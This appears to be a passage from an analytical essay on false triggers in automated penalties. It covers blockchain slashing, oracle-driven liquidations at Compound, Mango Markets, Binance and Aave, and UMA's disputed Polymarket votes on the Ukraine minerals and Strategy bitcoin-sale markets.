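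The current design does not use the committee. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* describes how operators set aside a portion of stake that only one service can slash. Each service writes its own slashing conditions and decides whether to include a veto. Symbiotic, a competing protocol, also makes the veto optional. A pool of deposits can allow immediate slashing or give a named "resolver" a fixed period to veto it. Separate portions limit how far the damage from a false trigger can spread, but they do not protect an operator from losing its portion because of a badly written rule.

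Services can also change their rules. In January 2026, EigenLayer's Protocol Council approved a 17.5-day delay before a service can replace the program that carries out its slashes. Two reviewers raised doubts, according to matt.nelson's (2026) report for the council. Kirk Baird of the security firm Sigma Prime pointed out that a service could avoid the delay by keeping the program's address and upgrading the code behind it. Gonçalo Sá doubted that a delay protects people who can't tell what has changed.

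A complaint on EigenLayer's forum describes a penalty controlled by the party that benefited from it. EigenLayer had introduced "redistributable" slashing, which sends slashed money to a chosen recipient instead of destroying it. *Protocol Council Evaluation* says this was meant to compensate people who had been harmed, as in insurance or lending. In *EigenYields Yield AVS slashed ~250M on March 29, 2026*, a delegator reports that the operator EigenYields set up its own service and used such a slash to move delegators' deposits into its own vaults. The delegator lost about 1.52 staked ether, worth $3,570. The 250 million in the title has no unit. An apparent reply from the operator called the move a "planned allocation" announced on 13 April, two weeks after the slash, and promised that delegators could withdraw from 12 May. Neither side mentions any misconduct that the slash was supposed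 to punish. If the account is right, the trigger was false and nobody outside the service could veto the slash.

EO's *On-chain-Subjective Slashing Framework*, written for the oracle network eOracle, treats slashing as a choice between precision and recall when a service can't verify the truth. Precision is the share of flagged reports that really are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent reports that the system flags. Suppose the system gives each report a probability $\alpha$ of being fraudulent and slashes the reporter when $\alpha > \lambda$. Raising the threshold $\lambda$ generally spares more honest reporters but lets more fraud through.

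False triggers are a particular problem for oracles. When a price really does collapse, the first honest reporter looks like a manipulator, because their report is far from both the previous price and everyone else's reports. Slashing outliers would encourage reporters to repeat the last result or copy the majority. If the majority were dishonest, it would also punish the honest reporters.

EO proposes applying checks in sequence, like levels of courts. Quick logical checks come first, such as whether the reported value is possible, followed by statistical tests and then human judgement. At each level, a report can be judged honest, judged fraudulent or passed on, but it should be judged fraudulent only when confidence is high. For faults that nobody can identify precisely, EO suggests lowering the reporter's rating, which reduces future income but leaves the deposit untouched.

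In the example from the first section, a detector flagged 95 violations and about 1,000 innocent actions out of a million. Suppose human reviewers examine every flag, and uphold 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. About 86 violations and 50 innocent actions then lead to penalties, so the share of penalties that are correct rises from 9% to 63%. The reviewers also wrongly dismiss nine or ten violations. At 15 minutes a case, the review takes about 270 hours.

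### Solana records the evidence first

Solana, another large blockchain, had no automated slashing when Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana* described the plans for it, and no validator there had ever been slashed. In an emergency, participants could agree to restart the network without an offender's stake, but this is slow and takes a lot of coordination.

The plan has two main stages. A first proposal, SIMD-0204, creates a program where anyone can submit proof that a validator produced two blocks for the same slot. The program checks the signatures and records the offence, but takes no money. Helius expected it to go live within months. A second proposal, SIMD-0212, would add penalties, but it was still under discussion and would need its own vote.

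The draft penalty resembles Polkadot's, with a tolerance built in. If the validators involved hold less than about 1% of all stake, they lose nothing. Above that, the loss rises slowly, to 1.2% of their stake when they hold 4.66% of all stake and 7.3% when they hold 10%. But duplicate blocks count ten times as heavily as voting offences, so their tolerance ends at about 0.1% of all stake.

Recording offences first shows how often the trigger fires, and on whom, before anyone loses money. This matters for Solana, where in September 2022 a validator's main machine and its spare became active together and produced duplicate blocks, causing an outage. Ankr made the same mistake on Ethereum three years later. Developers have since added safeguards, and Helius now considers accidental duplicates extremely unlikely. A period of recording without penalties would test that belief, though it can't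 show how validators will behave once money is at stake.

### Suspended accounts and what appeals measure

Unlike Polkadot, AI companies usually apply the penalty before hearing any appeal. When software flags an account for misuse, the company suspends it. They have a good reason to act first, since an account being used for fraud can do more harm every hour. But the user's loss begins before anyone has looked at the case. A person whose agents answer customers or place orders through that account loses all of them at once, and a successful appeal restores access without making up for the days in between. Kusama's validators were in a similar position with the rewards they missed.

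The share of appeals that succeed can be far from a detector's error rate, though readers may confuse the two when a company publishes its numbers of suspensions, appeals and reversals. Suppose a service has 10 million innocent accounts and suspends 100,000 accounts, 10,000 of them innocent. The false-positive rate is 10,000 out of 10 million, or 0.1%, and 10% of the suspensions are wrong. The share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals and how well reviewers judge. In the table, reviewers grant three quarters of the appeals from innocent people and reject all other appeals.

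| Situation | Appeals by innocent users | Appeals by others | Accounts restored | Appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 30% |
| Spammers automate their appeals | 2,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 | 4.7% |
| Few innocent users find the form | 400 | 3,000 | 300 | 8.8% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, a worse appeals process makes the company look better. A more reliable method is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of suspensions, including those that nobody appealed, to estimate the share that are wrong. Calculating the false-positive rate also requires an estimate of how many innocent accounts the detector checked.

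Polkadot's records can mislead in the same way, on a small scale. Its documentation describes three minor cases of validators contradicting themselves. One operator never asked for a cancellation, one asked and was refused, and one succeeded after recording the errors and opening the matter to technical experts. Half the appeals succeeded, but that is almost no evidence of how often the trigger is wrong. *Slashed For Significant Amount Yesterday* describes another case, in which an operator's mistake with keys affected 40 validators and cost over 1,000 KSM. A commenter explained that nobody had taken it to the council because the software had worked correctly. Large groups with a shared complaint are more likely to get a hearing. P2P alone had 45 validators at risk in 2021, while a single nominator has to find out about the slash, understand it and persuade strangers to vote.

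### The price of a second look

A waiting period before a penalty works only if the money can't be withdrawn in the meantime. Until July 2026, Polkadot's nominators had to wait 28 days to withdraw their coins, largely so that the funds would still be there to slash. The network then stopped slashing nominators and cut their wait to about two days, a change Paolo announced in *Staking Updates! Nominators no longer slashable & 2 day unbonding*. Validators still face both slashing and the long wait, and must now have a substantial stake of their own. The change protects nominators better than any appeal could, because they no longer lose coins over mistakes they couldn't have prevented.

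Even a long window for cancelling a penalty can close too soon. In *Cancel Deferred Slash 7126*, Will, an operator on Kusama, blamed a slash on a bug that had also delayed when the slash appeared. More time passed while he sought a technical verdict on whether he was at fault. He expected any cancellation to come too late, and had already compensated the people affected with his own money.

Some networks have used votes because they could not check the evidence automatically. On Cosmos, validators who double-signed on certain connected chains were slashed only if a public vote approved it. Two validators double-signed during a rushed upgrade of one such chain, Neutron, after deleting a file that protects against double signing. Informal Systems, a company that develops software for Cosmos, admitted that the resulting proposal had gone badly wrong and wasted much time and energy. It planned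 to replace the votes with automatic verification. A vote is a poor way to establish whether a validator double-signed, but it is more useful for deciding whether the validator deserves punishment.

That second question leaves voters a lot of discretion. On Centrifuge, a smaller network built with the same software as Polkadot, *Council Motion 57* cancelled a slash with four votes, two days before it was due. Its proposer thought a bug was the most likely cause. A commenter on the post-mortem of Polkadot's stalled election complained that validators' losses always get attention and compensation while nominators' losses get none. The cases above don't show whether this is true, but the well-documented refunds went to organised groups or to an operator who could present exact figures.

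The people who decide whether to cancel a penalty may also have money at stake. Kusama lets people vote with staked coins, so slashed validators and their nominators could vote on their own refund in December 2022. Nobody voted against it, which may have been because voters generally blamed the software or because hardly anyone stood to gain from upholding the slash. KIRA bars suspended validators from voting on any proposal, including the one to fine them. This prevents attackers from voting down their own punishment, but it also prevents validators that the software suspended by mistake from voting.

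## Wrong prices and automatic liquidations: Compound, Mango Markets and later cases

Polkadot can hold a penalty for weeks because the stake stays locked in the meantime. Lending programs can't wait that long, because collateral that is losing value may soon be worth too little to repay the lender. They let others take the collateral as soon as an oracle reports a price below a set limit. This forced sale, called a liquidation, is not a punishment, and the borrower has usually broken no rule, but the borrower still loses money automatically when a recorded condition is met. Several large cases show what happens when a correct program acts on a wrong price.

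### One small loan

A lender on a blockchain usually doesn't know who the borrower is and can't sue for the money. *Liquidations*, a study of the lending service Compound up to September 2020, describes how lenders usually require collateral worth more than the loan instead of relying on trust.

Suppose Ana deposits ten coins worth $100 each and borrows $700. The program allows a debt of up to 80% of the collateral's value. Lending services express the borrower's margin as a health factor:

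$$\text{health factor} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{collateral value}}{\text{debt}} = \frac{0.8 \times 1{,}000}{700} \approx 1.14$$

Once the health factor drops below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan. For Ana, this happens when the reported price of a coin is below $87.50.

Now the oracle reports a price of $87. A liquidator, usually a bot, repays half of Ana's debt and receives coins worth that amount plus a bonus, say 5%, which gives liquidators a reason to act quickly. Here the liquidator repays $350 and receives $367.50 worth of coins, or 4.22 coins at the reported price. Ana's loss depends on whether that price was correct.

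| | Coin really worth $87 | Coin really worth $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins taken | 4.22 | 4.22 |
| True value of those coins | $367.50 | $422.41 |
| Debt repaid for Ana | $350 | $350 |
| Ana's loss | $17.50 | $72.41 |

If the report was wrong, Ana loses about a quarter of the $300 she had in the loan, although she never exceeded the limit. The liquidator gains what she loses and may not know the price was wrong. Correcting the price afterwards doesn't return her coins.

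News reports usually give the total amount liquidated, which is much larger than the loss. Here the program sold $422 worth of coins, but it also cancelled $350 of debt.

### Compound and the price on one exchange

A price can also be too high. In November 2020, many users of Compound had borrowed DAI, a token designed to stay at $1. According to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations*, DAI briefly rose by 30% on the exchange Coinbase Pro, which was the source for Compound's oracle. If Ana had owed 700 DAI, the program would have counted her debt as $910, above her limit of $800. She would have lost coins even though their price hadn't changed and she hadn't borrowed any more.

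The Block counted $88.4 million of liquidations on Compound and about $8 million on another service, dYdX. Some reports use the tracking site LoanScan's figure of more than $100 million for Compound alone. The Block considered that figure inaccurate after checking the blockchain's records.

It is not clear that anyone manipulated the price. People did pay about $1.30 for DAI on Coinbase Pro. Ether was falling at the time, and some buyers may have needed DAI urgently to repay other loans before losing their own collateral. This is probably best described as a mistaken trigger caused by the choice of price source. The oracle correctly reported the price on one exchange, but that price was a poor measure of DAI's value elsewhere.

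The borrowers bore the loss. A proposal to pay them 8% of their liquidated value in Compound's own token, about $7 million in total, failed by a wide margin. According to Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails*, the general view in the debate was that the system had worked as designed. It had, because the rule was to follow Coinbase Pro. But the only reason this gives for making borrowers pay for a bad rule is that they had accepted it by taking out the loan.

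### Mango Markets and the price a trader moved

In less than an hour in October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg deliberately drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the lending and trading platform Mango Markets, and borrowed against his position. Mango's program valued the position at the inflated price and let him borrow about $110 million in cryptocurrency belonging to other users, as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* recounts.

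The inflated price of MNGO made the collateral look more valuable than it was, so the program issued a loan that it should not have issued. When the price fell back, the collateral no longer covered the debt. The loss fell on depositors, who had neither borrowed anything nor traded with Eisenberg.

Eisenberg later returned part of the money under a settlement that token holders had voted for. Mango Labs, a company connected with the platform, sued him for another $47 million. Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up* reports his lawyers' argument that the vote had settled the matter. Whether such a vote is legally binding was in dispute.

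In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place for the trial, and acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge did not declare the trading lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could still retry the two commodities charges.

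On wire fraud, the judge held that Eisenberg had not misrepresented the value of his collateral, because the platform had measured it automatically. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge also saw no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" created a duty to repay. Prosecutors appealed, filing their brief on 22 December 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" itself implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their health ratio above zero. They also argue that deceiving the software a bank uses to approve loans is still fraud, and that Mango's program is comparable because people controlled it too and could pause or change it.

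The acquittal is therefore weak support for "code is law", the idea that whatever a program permits is allowed. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the platform's functions mattered only for judging what Eisenberg did on the platform. The court assessed the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market. Someone who provokes a trigger usually has to change something outside the program, as Eisenberg did, and ordinary law still applies there. Even so, defendants have begun to cite the ruling, including two brothers charged in a case about the ordering of Ethereum transactions, as DL News' *Court dispatch* reported.

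### Binance, USDe and the choice of a fixed price

Binance, a conventional company that runs a large cryptocurrency exchange, had a problem much like Compound's during a market crash on 10 October 2025. The token USDe, designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about $0.65 on Binance while staying close to $1 on other major markets. Binance valued its customers' collateral by prices on its own exchange, so traders who had posted USDe lost positions they could have kept at other markets' prices. The low price lasted less than an hour. Some traders suspected a deliberate attack, but panic selling into a market with few buyers would also explain the fall.

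Binance paid the customers itself and put the total compensation at about $283 million, including losses on two other tokens whose prices had slipped in the same way. As a company, it could decide to protect its reputation this way without a vote.

Aave, a large lending service on Ethereum, had avoided this risk by valuing USDe the same as USDT, another dollar token, regardless of USDe's market price. *Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian*, a proposal on Aave's forum, explains why. USDe can temporarily trade below its value because sellers are nervous or buyers are scarce, even when the assets behind it are sound. Liquidating borrowers at such moments would hurt them for no reason.

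But if the assets behind USDe really failed, Aave would keep valuing the token at a dollar until someone changed the oracle by hand. Necessary liquidations wouldn't happen, so the fixed price moves the risk of error from borrowers to lenders, who could be left with loans that nobody would repay.

### Aave's safety cap in March 2026

Aave had its own false liquidations on 10 March 2026, and the wrong price came from a safety device. The token involved, wstETH, represents staked ether together with the rewards it has earned, so its value in ether rises slowly. To stop anyone from inflating that exchange rate and borrowing too much against it, Aave caps it:

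$$\text{cap} = \text{reference rate} + \text{growth per second} \times \text{seconds since the reference date}$$

If the actual rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap. The company Chaos Labs had built an automated program called a Risk Agent to keep the reference rate and date current. Aave's governance authorised it that morning, and it sent its first update about two hours later.

Chaos Labs' post-mortem, *Exchange Rate Misallignment on wstETH Core and Prime Instances* (2026), reports that nobody had updated the reference rate, 1.1572, for over a year. The agent tried to raise it to 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier, but Aave's code allowed an increase of only 3% every three days, so the new value was 1.1919. The reference date had no such limit and was set to seven days before the update, as planned. The formula therefore added only seven days of growth to a rate that was far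 too low, which produced a cap of about 1.1939, some 2.85% below the true rate. The date would have had to be about four months in the past to lift the cap above the true rate.

An error of less than 3% was enough to trigger liquidations because many borrowers had very thin margins. They had borrowed ether against wstETH, and Aave allows larger loans for such pairs because the two prices normally move together. *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), by LlamaRisk, another company that monitors risk for Aave, found 47 liquidations within two minutes. Every borrower affected had been within the limit one block earlier. Chaos Labs counted 34 affected accounts.

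People took much longer to respond. Chaos Labs had paused the agent's updates by 13:13 UTC, almost an hour and a half after the faulty one. The price was correct again at 15:54, four hours and eight minutes after the error.

The $26 million in The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) was roughly the debt that liquidators repaid, although the article gave the impression that the accounts had lost that much. LlamaRisk put the borrowers' loss at about $1.03 million. Roughly $761,000 of this was extra collateral that liquidators received because wstETH was priced too low, and $267,000 was liquidation bonuses. At the same ratio of loss to debt repaid, the largest single borrower, whose liquidator repaid $4.58 million, lost about $180,000.

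Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator of the oracle, but called the error a narrow edge case and denied that the design was flawed. LlamaRisk replied to the post-mortem that the 3% limit was a known, fixed feature of the code, and that the agent was supposed to respect it. LlamaRisk seems right, because software that calculates two linked settings should check whether it can apply both. But it also used the incident to ask for a role in approving updates, so it had something to gain from the criticism.

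### Who pays when nobody is to blame for the loan

TokenLogic (2026), in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, proposed refunding Aave's borrowers in full, about 513 ETH including a small goodwill payment. Much of the money had gone to liquidators, whose bots had competed to act first on the faulty update. Part of what the bots paid to go first went to the automated node that had delivered the update, and this produced a refund of about 141 ETH. Negotiating with one bot operator recovered another 42 ETH. After some returned fees, about 317 ETH remained for Aave's treasury, which its token holders control, to pay.

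Commenters agreed that borrowers should get their money back, but one objected to the treasury paying, arguing that a well-paid contractor has little financial reason to test its software if the treasury covers its every mistake. The commenter wanted Aave to pay the borrowers at once and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, directly or by reducing future fees. This would separate the question of whether borrowers deserve compensation from the question of who should pay it, which the Compound vote had combined.

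Charging the contractor would in effect create a bond, with the problem Qazi's model describes for honest providers. A company that must cover every loss will charge more or may decline the work. That is acceptable when the error was easy to prevent, but it would be harsher on an oracle operator who had correctly followed a bad rule, as at Compound.

Borrowers at Compound and Aave were equally innocent, but only Aave's had a strong claim to compensation in practice, because a named company admitted that its software had sent a wrong setting. Nobody had broken a rule at Compound, so voters would have had to admit that their own rule was bad and then pay for the losses. Kusama's voters made a similar distinction when they cancelled slashes caused by software bugs. A system that compensates only for admitted malfunctions will leave out people who lost money because of poor rules.

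### What better price checks cost

The simplest protection against a brief spike is to average prices over time. Suppose the price of Ana's coin falls to $65 for two minutes and then recovers. The average over the past hour drops only to about $98.80, so she keeps her coins.

The same average is dangerous when the fall is real. If the coin loses $1 a minute, a program that uses the latest price will allow liquidation after 13 minutes, while Ana's collateral is still worth $870. The hourly average takes about 39 minutes to reach the limit. By then a coin is worth about $61, and her ten coins are worth $87 less than her $700 debt. Averaging over a shorter period reduces that danger but gives less protection from spikes.

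Taking the median price from several exchanges would probably have prevented most of the Compound losses. If one exchange reports $1.30 for DAI and two others report $1.01, the median is $1.01. But the median lags when bad news moves the price on one exchange first. It also offers little protection for a token that trades thinly everywhere, because moving several small markets may not cost much more than moving one. Adding sources helps only if they don't fail together, a problem also seen in the panels of AI judges whose errors overlapped.

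Another option is to limit how fast a reported price can change. With a limit of 5% an hour, the oracle would need three hourly updates to bring Ana's coin from $100 to below $87.50, however far the true price had fallen. That gives people time to notice a false report, but it leaves lenders exposed if the report is true. Aave's limit applied to a setting used to calculate the price, where slow changes should have been harmless. It caused problems because it slowed only one of two settings that had to change together.

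A pause in liquidations would have had to be automatic to save Aave's borrowers, because all 47 liquidations were over before anyone could have intervened. One commenter proposed an automatic pause whenever the exchange rate drops unexpectedly. Chaos Labs replied that this could defeat the cap's purpose. If somebody inflates the market rate, the cap has to keep the rate Aave uses below the market rate, and a pause triggered by that gap would interfere with the protection when it was needed. The company was discussing ways to limit the damage from a single bad update without weakening the cap.

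Pauses also affect people who had nothing to do with the error. Aave immediately cut its wstETH borrowing limits, which had been 180,000 on one market and 70,000 on another, to 1 on each. Four days later, the cuts were still in place, and *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (ACI and Chaos Labs, 2026) proposed restoring the old limits.

The Aave error had a simpler remedy than any of these. According to LlamaRisk, running the update on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the error before anyone lost money. Comparing the new cap with the current exchange rate would also have revealed it, and Chaos Labs has promised to add a check of this kind. A live price may be out of date within minutes, but Aave had not changed this setting for more than a year and could easily have waited another day to test the update.

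LlamaRisk also recommended asking, before giving any such agent authority, what would happen if it sent the most extreme update its limits allow. For this agent, that check would have shown that each change could be within the limits and still produce a false price. LlamaRisk could see the settings that reached the blockchain, but not the software that chose them. It argued that reviewing agents already in use would still be worthwhile, because the limits on what each agent can change are visible on the blockchain.

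## A disputed fact put to a vote: the Polymarket market on Ukraine's minerals

An oracle can check a price against prices elsewhere, but somebody has to read the news to decide whether a government has agreed to a deal. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, needs thousands of such decisions. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When people disagree about the answer, Polymarket relies on UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on it. In March 2025, UMA's token holders voted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet reached one.

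### From a bonded answer to a vote

According to UMA's documentation, a request contains a question, rules for answering it, a reward and the size of the bond. Someone who believes the answer is known proposes it and deposits the bond. Anyone may then dispute the proposal by depositing a bond as well, within a window that usually lasts between two hours and two days. If nobody does, UMA accepts the answer, returns the bond and pays the reward.

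On Polymarket the bond is usually $750 and the reward, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*, is $2. A proposer with no bet in the market therefore has to be right more than 99.7% of the time to break even, ignoring anything they might gain by winning a dispute. A successful disputer receives half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and an unsuccessful one loses $750, so disputing is profitable on average when the chance of winning is above two thirds. People who hold shares in the market may have far more at stake than either bond.

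*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs 185,550 questions from blockchain records and shows that a first dispute on Polymarket usually restarts the process. Someone proposes an answer again, typically within an hour, and a dispute over that second proposal can send the question to a vote.

People who have staked UMA tokens then have 24 hours to commit to an answer without showing it, and another 24 hours to reveal it. They can choose "Yes", "No", "too early", or an even split for questions without a clear answer. An answer wins once 65% of the staked tokens back it. UMA takes 0.1% of the stake from everyone who chose another answer or didn't vote, and gives it to those who chose the winning answer.

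### Why voters try to predict the majority

The penalty is about four times the share that Ethereum initially takes for double signing. A single penalty is mild, since stakers earn roughly 17% a year and would make up the loss in about two days. But the penalty applies to every vote, and a staker who missed 1,000 of them would lose about 63% of their tokens, not counting rewards. Stakers therefore have a reason to vote on everything, including questions they have not studied.

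They also have a reason to guess what others will say. If $q$ is the probability that a voter's answer wins, then

$$\text{expected loss} = 0.001 \times \text{stake} \times (1 - q).$$

Suppose Vera has staked 10,000 tokens. She is 90% sure that the true answer is "No", but thinks there is an 80% chance that "Yes" will win. On average, she would lose 8 tokens by voting "No" and 2 by voting "Yes". Her own view of the facts helps her avoid a loss only if it helps her predict how others will vote. The human auditors in *TRUST* have the same incentive to vote for the answer they expect to win.

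*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest. The economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, so a clever entrant ignores her own taste.

UMA's designers accept that the majority defines the correct answer. According to UMA's FAQ, there is "no single source of truth", only a consensus among voters acting in their own interest. The designers argue that truth is the easiest thing for people to agree on when they can't see each other's votes. This is plausible for a question like who won the Super Bowl, but less so if the wording allows two answers or if everybody knows how a very large holder is likely to vote.

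### The vote of March 2025

The question was "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reported that the price of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. Ukraine had not agreed to a deal, but someone proposed "Yes", someone else disputed it, and the vote upheld the proposal.

Polymarket had published a clarification that it was too early to settle the market. It later conceded that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure". Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* quotes both statements. Like the Compound vote on compensation, the refusal rested on the procedure having been followed, even though that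 procedure had produced a result Polymarket itself considered premature.

Press reports described a $7 million bet, but Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) specify in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that this was trading volume. Volume counts a share again each time it is resold, so the sum that depended on the answer was probably smaller. The $750 bond was still tiny by comparison, at about one part in 9,300 of the volume. A bond that small can discourage a careless proposal by someone with no bet, but not a false one by a trader with a large position. For such cases, Polymarket depended on the dispute and the vote.

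If Polymarket's clarification was correct, the result also penalized people who had been right. Under UMA's rules, voters who chose "too early" or "No" lost 0.1% of their stake to those who chose "Yes", and the person who disputed the premature answer lost a bond. These were false triggers, which the software could not detect because its only evidence about Ukraine was the vote.

### A captured vote or voters on autopilot

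Many users blamed a single large holder, and Polymarket spoke of a governance attack. Early reports said that one person had cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* (2025) named an account, BornTooLate.Eth, that held more than 1.3 million tokens and had voted "Yes". The two holdings may overlap, but a name on a blockchain account doesn't show who owns it or how many other accounts the owner controls.

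The profits seem small for a deliberate attack. According to CoinDesk, the largest winner made just over $55,000 and the biggest loser lost around $73,000. BornTooLate.Eth had been buying tokens for more than a year, at an estimated cost of over $2 million. The holder still owned the tokens after the vote and earned rewards on them, so that cost is weaker evidence against an attack than it looks. An attacker could also have divided the winnings among several accounts. Still, $55,000 is a poor return for someone who would lose more than that if the token's price fell by 3%.

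*Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* reports another explanation, from a user on X who blamed negligence. According to this user, Polymarket published its clarification only after everyone had committed their votes, so large holders who had committed to "Yes" could no longer change to "too early". They could have refused to reveal their votes, which might have pushed the question into another round, but they revealed them to avoid the penalty.

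The mechanism makes this believable. A holder with tokens worth $2 million would have lost about $2,000 by staying silent while the others revealed "Yes". If enough holders had stayed silent, "Yes" would have fallen short of 65%, but none could count on the others to do the same. UMA's supporters could therefore say that the oracle had worked as intended, since voters had followed its incentives.

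Fear of a penalty explains why voters revealed "Yes", but not why they had committed to it before any deal existed. They may have read "agrees" loosely, since news reports said a deal was in progress, or copied a position they expected to win. A large holder known to favour "Yes" could also have made it the safest choice for everyone else. Influence and habit would then both have contributed, and the voting record wouldn't show how much each mattered.

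*SoK* found in October 2025 that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and that it took 13 to exceed 65%. If the shares were similar in March, a "Yes" majority needed support from several wallets, although one person can own more than one.

### How often people dispute answers, and who decides

UMA says 99.8% of its requests settle without a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a dispute rate of about 1.5%. For Polymarket alone, Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025, or 1.0%. Only 253 of those disputes were over a request that replaced an earlier one, so most disputed questions were disputed only once.

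The rarity of disputes is weak evidence of how many accepted answers are wrong, because someone has to notice an error within the window and think that voters will agree. A person who is sure of the facts but expects only an even chance of winning the vote has no financial reason to dispute, unless she also holds shares in the market.

When people do dispute an answer, they often have good reason. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes held before June 2026.

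| Result of the vote | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

More than half of the votes therefore rejected a proposal only because it came too soon. Some of those proposers turned out to have the right answer. UMA gives the example of someone who names the winner of the Super Bowl five minutes before the game ends. That person can lose the bond even if the team wins. This penalty is fair if its purpose is to stop people from settling bets early, but it isn't evidence that the proposer lied.

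A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026, as reported in The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. It linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial interest in the result. Having an account is not misconduct, and one interested voter may not change the outcome, but UMA rewards votes without regard to such interests.

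Liu and colleagues also examined when buying a vote could be profitable. A market is safe from a profit-seeking attacker only if the stake needed to control the vote is worth at least as much as the attacker could gain. In 24 of about 3,000 disputed markets, the possible gain was larger than that stake. This estimate is pessimistic because it counts all the money riding on a market as the possible gain, and an attacker would rarely hold every losing share.

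The comparison is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that a successful attacker would forfeit the stake. UMA penalizes only voters in the minority, so an attacker who wins keeps the stake and collects from the honest voters. To deter attacks, UMA instead relies on making stakers wait a week to withdraw their tokens, by which time the price should have fallen if the vote was corrupt. Liu and colleagues object that this fall would bear no relation to the gain from a particular market and would compensate nobody. *SoK* adds that a lower token price would make the next attack cheaper.

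### A managed oracle with approved proposers

UMA has since built a version with more human control. OpenZeppelin (2025), a company that reviews blockchain code, described two new roles in its first audit of this version. Administrators decide which accounts may propose answers, and request managers can change the bond, the window and the list of proposers for a single question. The audit began on 27 March 2025, two days after the minerals market jumped to 100%, so developers had evidently started work before the scandal, though it may have made the new controls more urgent.

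Limiting proposals to approved proposers could prevent many premature answers. Nechepurenko found 144 disputes among 55,132 proposals (0.26%) on the contract that uses the managed oracle. An older version of the standard contract had 711 disputes among 27,831 proposals (2.6%), but another older version had a rate of only 0.8%. It is unclear how much of the decline came from the approved list, because the contracts handled different questions at different times and the records don't show who was allowed to propose when.

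The managed oracle also concentrates proposals among a few addresses. In September 2025 a single address made 66% of proposals and the top five made 85%. By November these shares had fallen to 45% and 71%. In those months, more than 99.7% of first proposals in settled cases matched the final answer. This rate measures agreement with the answer UMA finally accepted, not accuracy, so the "Yes" in the minerals market would also count as a match.

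Despite these changes, the same token holders still vote on disputed answers. OpenZeppelin audited further changes in July 2026, when UMA was connecting the oracle to the second version of Polymarket's contracts. It found no critical or high-severity problems, and UMA fixed all eight medium-severity ones. One of them resembled the mismatched limits in Aave's accident. If an administrator raised the minimum dispute window above the maximum already recorded for a market, UMA could never open or reopen that question.

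The audit assumed that everyone with special permissions was honest and competent, and it excluded problems that only a malicious insider could cause. That is normal for a code review, but it means a good result doesn't show whether an insider might favour one answer. Only an approved account can settle a request, and no time limit forces it to act, so a market can remain unresolved indefinitely. This shifts some power over such a market from token holders to UMA's and Polymarket's staff.

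According to OpenZeppelin's audit, the new system stores each clarification permanently. OpenZeppelin assumes that voters take updated rules into account at once, but voters who have already committed can't do so, which was the complaint about March 2025. Publishing clarifications earlier is better protection, and Polymarket mostly does this. Nechepurenko matched its official clarifications to individual requests and found that in 83% of these pairings the clarification came between the opening of the request and the first proposal. In about 7%, it came after a proposal or even after settlement.

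### A sale in May that became public in June

In the minerals case, most observers agreed that no deal existed. In another case, in June 2026, nobody disputed that the event had happened, only whether it counted. Polymarket had asked whether MicroStrategy, a company now called Strategy that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins for roughly $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. Two proposals to resolve the market as "No" were disputed, and the question went to a vote.

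According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), traders on the "Yes" side argued that the rules concerned whether a sale took place, and that Strategy itself had confirmed one. The other side replied that nobody could have known of it by the deadline. Polymarket added a note on 1 June that confirmation after the deadline didn't qualify. "No" then won with 98.6% of the voting power.

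Both readings are defensible. "Sells by 31 May" most naturally refers to the date of the sale, and a trader who correctly predicted the sale could reasonably expect to win. But if late evidence always counted, a market could never close safely, because someone might reveal an old sale months later. A sensible rule could give the company a few days to report. The problem was that Polymarket stated its choice only after the sale had become public and people had placed their bets.

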